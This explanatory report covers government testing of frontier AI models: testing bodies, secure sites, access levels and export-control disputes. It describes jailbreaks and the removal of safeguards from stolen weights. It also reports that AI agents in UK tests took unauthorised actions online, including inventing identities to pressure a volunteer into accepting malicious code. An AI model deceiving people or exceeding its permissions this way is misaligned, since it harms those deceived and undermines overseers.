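# Government-run AI model evaluations at secure facilities: who runs the tests, who may observe, and who may access the models

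## What a government test of an AI model at a secure facility involves

Several governments now test advanced AI models to find out whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Some tests take place before the developer releases the model, and some take place at a secure facility, which is a site with controlled entry, vetted staff and isolated computers. The site may also be cleared for classified information. One US testing body is a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, according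 to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings.

### The model and its weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished model consists of a very long list of weights, which engineers also call parameters, and a comparatively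 short program that uses them to turn an input into an answer.

A thief who copies the weights avoids the time and cost of months of training. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, the weights hold the developer's whole investment in compact, executable form, and a competitor could run or adapt a stolen copy at negligible marginal cost. The thief would still need suitable chips, the program and the architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers therefore want the architecture protected too, though they expect an attacker to target the finished weights first.

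Anyone who steals a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and much of the effect of that training is stored in the weights. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), relatively few further training examples can remove the refusals and leave the model's abilities intact. The thief can then pass the altered model on, and the developer cannot recall the copies or cut off access as it could by closing a customer's account.

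### What the testers do

An evaluation is a set of questions or tasks given to a model and scored to measure what it can or will do. The simplest kind resembles a school exam. The evaluators decide what ability to measure, choose the questions, fix the wording and the settings, run the model and mark the answers against a key or a marking scheme. Often a second AI model does the marking. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking those marks against human judgement on a sample. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Other evaluations let the model use tools over a long task, or compare people who have the model's help with people who have only an internet search.

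A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with CAISSI. Experts based the questions on procedures that could be used for good or harm. The set is meant to measure uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. Accuracy was generally around 50%, and the best model reached about 67%. When models flagged a question as having a possible harmful use, they usually still answered it. Ability and willingness to answer are separate measures, and neither is a good predictor of the other.

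A model that refuses to answer a test question scores zero even if it could have answered, and a badly written prompt can have the same effect. Evaluators therefore spend much of their effort on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the score reflects the model's real ability. They also ask for a reduced-safeguard model, a version with its refusals and filters weakened or removed. According to NIST, developers frequently supply such versions to the US centre. These versions are more dangerous than the public product. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious evaluator could use one in a cyberattack.

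### Why some tests need a secure site

NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes risks from cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons in the centre's remit. Nuclear weapons belong in the same group. In each of these fields, the scarcity of expertise helps keep small groups from doing enormous harm, and a model that supplies the expertise removes that obstacle. Governments also know things about these fields that companies do not. A private developer cannot lawfully write a realistic question about a classified weapon design or check whether the model's answer is right.

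The clearest reason for using a secure site is that some of the test material is classified. US law treats nuclear weapon design information as classified from the moment it exists, so a probing question on the subject and its answer key are both classified, and testers cannot send them to a company's ordinary servers. Parts of the cyber testing are classified too. In June 2026 the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* called for a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of AI models.

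A test may also be held at a secure facility to protect the model, since a developer may be unwilling to give testers access over the internet to an unreleased version with reduced safeguards. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) list ways remote testing can go wrong, from an evaluator storing a password carelessly to a foreign intelligence service breaking into the evaluator's network. They therefore prefer testing on site.

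Much government testing doesn't need a secure facility, which is meant for tests where a leak could do serious harm. CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, and a tester can put ordinary chemistry questions to a model through the same kind of connection a customer uses.

### Who takes part, and what each has to protect

The *developer* is the company or body that trained the model. The *evaluator* designs, runs and scores the test. The *host* controls the building and computers used for the test. An *observer* may watch the test or check its records but does not run it, and often comes from another country. One organisation can hold two of these roles. A developer that invites government testers into its own offices is also the host, and a government laboratory that runs its own questions on its own machines is both evaluator and host.

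Between them they have three things to protect:

- **The weights and the code that runs them.** These belong to the developer, which stands to lose its product. The developer's government may care as much as the company does, since a rival state could gain years of work from one copy.
- **The test questions.** These belong to the evaluator. Some are classified, and they may show what a government knows about a weapon or which attacks it fears. Even harmless questions lose their value once they are out, because a model trained on them scores higher than its ability warrants. Scale kept the DualChem questions private for that reason.
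- **The results.** Both sides have a stake in these. A full record of a test contains the model's answers, and the correct ones may be instructions for doing harm. Charnock and colleagues mention details of specific pathogens and of weaknesses in safeguards as things a transcript could expose. A bare score is safer to share, but it still tells a rival how capable the model is.

The evaluator's questions and the developer's model weights are both secret, but a test has to bring them together on the same computer. If the evaluator sends the questions to the developer's computers, the developer can read them and could train its next model to do well on them or to look harmless. If the developer sends the weights to the evaluator's computers, the evaluator's staff could copy them.

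In March 2026 the US centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing on data its users cannot see. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives the aim as rigorous measurement even when the models, data or test questions must stay confidential. One approach uses secure enclaves, processors that encrypt data in memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest a more ordinary measure: showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This depends on the law being able to punish whoever breaks the agreement, so it offers weaker protection against an inspector who goes home to another country.

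Observers complicate a test because they need reason to believe that the model on the machine is the real one, that the questions were probing and that the scores were reported honestly, but they are not supposed to learn the weights or the questions. Tlaie and Farrell expect states to resist letting foreigners near sensitive AI infrastructure, both for fear of espionage and because states see such visits as an intrusion on their sovereignty. They also note that AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors into nuclear facilities.

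### How deeply a tester can look

Some of the conflict depends on how much of the model the tester needs to see. The usual scale comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which borrowed its terms from software testing. The table's "indirect white-box" is the same as the paper's "de facto white-box".

| Level of access | What the tester can do | A test it makes possible |
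|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Put a private set of chemistry questions to the model and mark the answers |
| Grey-box | Also read some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | Measure how close the model came to the correct answer when it gave a wrong one |
| Indirect white-box | Run any analysis on the weights through a controlled interface, without being able to copy them | Train the model further on a few dangerous examples and see whether a suppressed ability returns |
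| Full white-box | Open, change and copy the weights | Trace an answer back through the internal connections that produced it |

Researchers define the levels of access differently. Charnock and colleagues count some further training of the model as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for the two white-box levels. Depth of access is also separate from whether the model's safeguards are reduced, since a tester can have a reduced-safeguard model and still see only its outputs.

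Black-box testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can never show that it lacks one, because there are far too many possible inputs to try and the one prompt that works may be one nobody thought of. For a government worried about weapons, missing such an ability is a serious mistake. This is the case for also examining the model's internals, which gives a second source of evidence, though an imperfect one because methods for interpreting them are still immature. Black-box results remain useful because they record what the system actually does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have.

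The argument against stronger access is leakage, since more access brings the tester closer to being able to rebuild the system, according to the same paper. Even with grey-box access, a tester may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from the probabilities alone. Indirect white-box access looks like a natural compromise because, in Casper and colleagues' comparison, it allows every technique that full access allows except copying the weights. But the interface is hard to build. Some harmless-looking outputs, such as the weights multiplied by the signals passing through them, could let a tester reconstruct the weights, so somebody has to decide which requests are safe. When they wrote, it was still an open research problem how to make an interface flexible enough for serious testing but restrictive enough to prevent reconstruction.

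Outside testers have mostly had black-box access for short periods. According to Charnock and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations. A week is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Deeper access also helps testers little if they don't have time to use it.

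### An invented example

In the following hypothetical case, a company in country A has trained a model with one trillion parameters. Stored at two bytes per parameter, which is common, the weights take up two terabytes. They would fit on a portable drive, and copying them over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes.

Before the company releases the model, the testing institute of A's government wants to know how much the model could help with chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The institute has written 500 classified questions and asked the company for a version of the model with reduced safeguards. The test takes place at a guarded site in A, on computers that belong to a government laboratory. So the company is the developer, the institute is the evaluator and the laboratory is the host.

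The observers come from country B. The two governments have agreed to hold back any model that scores above a certain level, and B will keep to this only if it is satisfied that A's tests are genuine. Its observers worry that A will load a weaker model, ask easy questions or report a false score. A worries that the observers will leave with the weights or the questions. At a page each, the 500 questions come to about 1.5 megabytes, less than a millionth the size of the weights. A strict limit on the data leaving the building would therefore greatly slow the theft of the weights but do almost nothing to protect the questions.

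## Which government bodies run the tests and on what authority

The United States divides testing between two agencies, unlike the invented example, in which one institute wrote the questions, ran the test and reported the score. CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, examines models under agreements with their developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, gained the deciding role on cyber abilities in June 2026. No US statute requires developers to give either agency a model for testing. European Union law does require developers to provide models for testing. China also compels cooperation, but its rules serve mainly to control what chatbots tell the public.

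### The testing centre in the Commerce Department

CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, came out of President Biden's 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. The Commerce Department assigned CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to be the industry's main contact in government. So CAISI can test a model only if the company agrees or if the model is already public. For instance, it didn't need permission to evaluate models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because anyone can download them.

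Five American developers have announced agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the centre's new instructions, as PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* recounts. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover tests before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. NIST reports more than 40 evaluations without saying how many took place before release, while PYMNTS counts them all as pre-release tests. NIST writes only that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced safeguards, so some tests presumably go ahead without such versions.

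CAISI is small and has no weapons programme, so it draws on other agencies' expertise through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health has expertise in biology. Evaluators from these agencies may take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give it feedback through the taskforce. The NSA was therefore already helping with model evaluations before the president gave it a leading role.

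Chris Fall became director of CAISI in the spring, after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days in the post. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order (cited in Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre continue its work alongside the NSA and publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

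### What the June 2026 order sets up

The White House order of 2 June, number 14409, concerns cyber abilities only. It leaves testing for biological, chemical and nuclear risks where it was, with CAISI and its partner agencies. For cyber it sets out four steps, and agencies had 60 days to prepare them:

1. **Build the benchmark.** Three bodies jointly develop a classified way of measuring a model's cyber abilities, and they set the threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". They are the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. They must consult several others, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House, and the Commerce Department through NIST.
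2. **Designate the model.** The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model has passed the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. **Give the government access.** A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
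4. **Choose the partners.** The developer and the government together select the organisations that will have the model early, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

The order assigns responsibility for the benchmark to three bodies, though some reporting, including Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), attributes it to the NSA alone. The NSA's director has the final say on which models are designated as covered. The order requires consultation with the Commerce Department on the benchmark but not on designation, so Commerce's CAISI has no guaranteed say in that decision.

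The 30 days end when the first outside partners receive the model. The law firm Fenwick's guide, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, notes that the public usually gets a model after the partners do, so the delay before public release can run longer than 30 days. In May, President Trump refused to sign an earlier draft that allowed 90 days, telling reporters that he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. If the government gets the full 30 days, it would still have more time than outside testers usually get.

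Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court. A company can decline to join the programme, but it cannot refuse the designation. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected in Breaking Defense that the NSA decides the designation through a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest".

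How much the label matters is less clear than Koopman suggests. The order attaches no penalty or duty to it. The NSA would also need the developer's help to test an unreleased model, although it could test a released one as any customer might. The label marks a model as a possible danger but also as a useful tool, since under the order CISA is to help agencies, rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered models for defence.

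### The framework of August 2026

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline, and the White House declined to disclose its contents, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The White House had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Most of what outsiders know about the document comes from a meeting on 4 August, when representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, reviewed it at the White House. The fullest account is 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Officials gave the details only to the companies present. The participants discussed whether they needed another meeting to settle remaining points, so it is uncertain how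 final the text was. The White House had assigned the lead jointly to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and the treasury and commerce secretaries.

The framework covers only closed models, which a company keeps on its own servers and lets customers use over the internet. It excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On the day of the meeting, Cairncross told a security conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted American open models to become the world's first choice, as Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported. The administration argues that open models lower costs, help academic research and let organisations keep sensitive data away from AI companies.

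The exclusion is hard to defend as a testing policy, though. If testers find something alarming the week after release, a company can withdraw a closed model but can't recall the copies of an open one that people have already downloaded. CAISI can still evaluate open models once they are public, as it did DeepSeek's, but by then it can only warn people about what it finds.

### The NSA as tester and as user

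Before the order, the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should do this work, The Washington Post reported in May. The administration seemed to want the intelligence agencies to lead, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for those agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking, but he wanted the Commerce Department involved as well.

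The case for the NSA rests on its decades of experience breaking codes and entering foreign networks. A test of hacking ability is only as good as its designers' knowledge of real attacks. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models (deliberately attack them to find weaknesses). That seems too strong, given CAISI's record, but few would dispute that the NSA knows more about cyberattacks than a measurement agency does.

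The NSA also wants to use the models it assesses. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that "we want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency was experimentally using versions of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills that Anthropic has kept from general release. The NSA was using it to test the defences of American military networks, and was testing how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. These uses give the agency reasons to see a strong model early that have little to do with protecting the public from it. No public evidence suggests that this has influenced a designation, but the benchmark is classified, so outsiders couldn't tell if it had.

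Defense One notes that "access" could mean the NSA uses a model through the company's own service, runs a copy inside a government system, or receives it for security testing. Kosiba did not say which applied, or whether any company had yet handed over an unreleased model under the new programme.

Other agencies have received models mostly as users. CISA got full access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the model, in June, before the White House had set clear terms for its use, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to federal customers generally in August through an approved business service, a month after their public release. Neither kind of access is a safety evaluation, so the number of agencies with access to a model is a poor guide to how many have tested it.

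The intelligence agencies' role grew again in October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that President Trump had chosen Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force on AI. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

In December VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. VandeHei also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and had asked companies to pause research that might help break encryption, but named no sources for these claims and no models. The NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). If VandeHei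 is right about the rejected models, the NSA's influence over releases already goes well beyond anything in the June order.

### The export controls of 12 June

Ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming any licensing of AI models, the government used export-control law to force two models off the market. That law lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export.

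The models were Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was the public version, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had some of those safeguards removed and went only to vetted organisations. On 12 June Anthropic received a directive to suspend access for every foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, it switched both models off for all customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider how they would check their users' nationality.

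Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It mainly involved asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor weaknesses that were already known, and the company argued that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company also said that the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

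The concern came from a report by Amazon, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else. The government restored access to Mythos for about 100 organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported workaround more than 99% of the time.

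Anthropic had also accepted conditions listed in a letter from Lutnick that Reuters had seen (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The company would look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

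OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while the controls were in force. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners on 26 June and shared their names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI released the model broadly in July, after the administration agreed.

### How voluntary the American system is

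Critics from different political camps drew the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had in practice created an involuntary system of preapproval, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the result "a licensing system in disguise". Cato objected that officials had justified the controls with verbal evidence and that nobody had reported an expert-led evaluation.

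The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, makes the longest version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that through these steps together, the government now sets the standard a model must meet, helps decide who gets it early and influences when the public can have it. The think tank does not deny that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to provide that power openly, with disclosure of the reasons and review by the courts. Anthropic similarly wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

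The administration maintains that the programme is voluntary. The House Republican Policy Committee's (2026) summary of the order describes an "early look" at powerful models and stresses that there is no licensing. Cairncross has argued that a regulatory regime would strangle the industry and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted, and that the government should instead have a flexible arrangement for exchanging information with companies. On 30 September the White House announced a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which centres on independent audits and internal controls. Duball took this as a sign that self-regulation would continue (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

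Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, also reads the order as weak, treating it as a textbook case of soft law, meaning rules that nobody can enforce directly. Officially, a company that ignores the programme risks only its reputation. But Liu expects such rules to gain force over time because the government is a large customer. For example, a voluntary cybersecurity framework that NIST published in 2014 became binding on federal agencies in 2017, then spread to companies through government contracts.

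The two sides are partly talking about different powers. The disclaimer of licensing covers only section 3 of the order and leaves the Commerce Department's separate authority over exports untouched. So the administration can truthfully call its testing programme voluntary and still be able to take a model away from its users at a few hours' notice. That ability probably matters more to a company deciding whether to cooperate than the programme being voluntary. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly says in 高's article that once the White House decides a model threatens national security, its developer has no real room to refuse.

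Still, the June episode is poor evidence for one part of the licensing argument, the Center for American Progress's claim that the administration is "punishing companies for not complying with its requests". Nothing public shows that Anthropic had refused a test. The company had let the government examine Fable before launch, and the government still imposed the controls, based on a third party's report. Other developers may have learned that government testing would not protect them from such controls. A real licence would at least have given Anthropic a published standard and a decision it could rely on.

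GPT-5.6 is the better example for the critics because the government shaped its launch in advance with only a request. Developers can still legally decline the tests, but they have much less freedom over the release itself, and no public rule defines the limits of that freedom.

### How other governments get access

Four other systems are useful comparisons. The table lists the main testing bodies, whether they can force a developer to cooperate, and their areas of expertise.

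| Government | Who does the testing | Power to compel access | Main expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI with other agencies; the NSA designates models for cyber | None for testing, though export controls can restrict a model | Cyberattack and weapons, including classified knowledge |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | None | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse, behaviour of AI agents |
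| European Union | AI Office, with outside experts | Yes, for models on the EU market | Compliance and systemic risk, with much technical work contracted out |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, with the state media and technology regulator | None | Testing in several languages and in finished applications |
| China | Internet regulator and its local offices; state institutes and laboratories | Yes, for services offered to the public | Control of content; research on dangerous abilities sits elsewhere |

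The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in 2023 as a government taskforce and hired researchers from AI companies and universities, which gave it a larger technical staff than most of its counterparts. No statute entitles it to access models, so it relies on agreements with developers, who decide which version to provide and for how long. Foreign pressure could also disrupt this access, as the US request to withhold models from Britain shows.

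The institute has done demanding work despite its lack of legal power. In August 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW, it published results from 122 test runs with agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself with software tools. The institute catalogued 19 unauthorised actions that the agents took on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. By publishing the results, the institute embarrassed two companies whose goodwill it depended on and disclosed that its own tests had reached the open internet.

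The **European Union's** AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the five under the EU's AI Act. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these don't settle whether the provider is complying, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the whole Union, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

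To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through the kind of interface that customers use or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 also allows the Commission to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to use them.

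The Office's remit has two gaps compared with the American programme. The AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Office cannot insist on examining a model not yet released in Europe. National security also remains the responsibility of the member states. The Office has no weapons laboratories or code-breakers of its own, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with evaluating risks such as cyberattack and chemical or biological weapons. It can compel access to a model more easily than CAISI can, but it is less well placed to write the most sensitive test questions.

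Singapore's AI Safety Institute sits in a research centre at Nanyang Technological University and works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the regulator for media and technology. The institute cannot compel access to a model. Singapore has no large developer of frontier models, so the institute has concentrated on testing methods. This work includes joint exercises with institutes in other countries on whether safeguards hold up in languages other than English. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Malay or Tamil, which few other governments have as much practical reason to check.

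**China.** No single Chinese body corresponds to CAISI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has the legal power. Under rules in force since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. When the authorities inspect a service, the provider must explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help. An opinion piece from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes this as a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may tell them. The description is hostile but fair for services open to the public. The rules don't cover models that a company or laboratory uses only internally.

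The official tests mostly assess the content of a model's answers, so a chatbot could pass them and still be good at helping hackers. A 2024 technical standard supporting the rules calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Its list of risks starts with political content, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights.

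Other Chinese institutions research abilities of that kind. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, under the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has evaluated leading models for cyber and biological risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in 2025, represents several such institutions abroad. None of them can order a company to submit a model, so a foreign government looking for a Chinese partner in mutual testing would have to choose between a regulator with the power to demand access and laboratories with more expertise in what to test for.

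## How one government gets to test another country's model

Anyone can test a foreign model whose weights are public, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models. To test a closed model, a government needs the consent of the company that owns it. It may also need the consent of that company's government, as the White House showed in September 2026. Allies have tested closed American models together since 2024. The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk, and none of the proposed schemes for testing between them has been put into practice.

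### Joint tests among allies

In late 2024, the American and British institutes tested two closed models before release: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two published joint reports in November and December. They tested both models on biology, cyberattack and software development. They also tested Claude's safeguards, which testers could usually get past with known jailbreaks. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking exercises, while the best comparison model solved 35%.

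Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, take these tests as evidence that public bodies can audit a private model and share information across a border. That conclusion is fair for two close allies and two willing companies.

The international network of institutes had run three joint exercises by July 2025, all of them mainly about method. For the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in October and November 2024. They used public benchmarks that leading models had largely mastered, because they wanted to see how three teams would go about the same test. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores:

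| Benchmark | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K), % correct | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions (SQuAD2.0), F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The gap in mathematics came from unintended differences in the teams' software. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples first, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight. But after sharing their code and reading the transcripts together, they found that their software extracted the model's answers differently and cut off long answers at different points. The gap in reading came from deliberate choices. The American team wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the other two gave it only basic instructions.

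These differences matter for any agreement that sets a limit on a test score. Suppose two countries had agreed to hold back any model that scored above 92% on the mathematics test. Singapore would have cleared Llama after its first run and the United States would have held it back, though both teams used the same model and questions and neither was cheating. The teams found the fault because they could read each other's code and transcripts. Rivals who kept their questions secret would have much more trouble finding such a fault.

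The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Australia's Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the exercise's leaders. The third exercise, on agents, was the largest, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes its two halves. Singapore led tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, using one open model, one closed model and about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. In their best languages, the models behaved safely in about 57% and 35% of cases, compared with top rates of about 99% in the earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversation. Two other models acted as judges and disagreed with human markers about 23% and 28% of the time, usually by being too lenient.

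The other half tested two open models on hacking. Testers from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran them on two public benchmarks, then colleagues from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped read the transcripts. In 13% to 40% of the failed tasks, the models had run into faults in the test computers. UK AISI notes that this may have made the models look less capable than they were. A foreign government that received only the final score could not tell whether a low score was due to a weak model or a badly prepared test.

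The United States remains in the network but is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise. NIST wrote in February 2026 that CAISI would use the network to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and for sound measurement. The exercises gave the institutes practice in working together, but they were meant to compare methods, and several of the models were open, so they did little to settle how a government gets access to a secret model.

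### The dispute over British access in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic launched its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without giving the British institute access, although the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before launch. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. Anthropic did not explain the decision, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). It also did not connect the decision to the institute's finding that the previous version, Mythos 5, had used fake identities in a cyber test.

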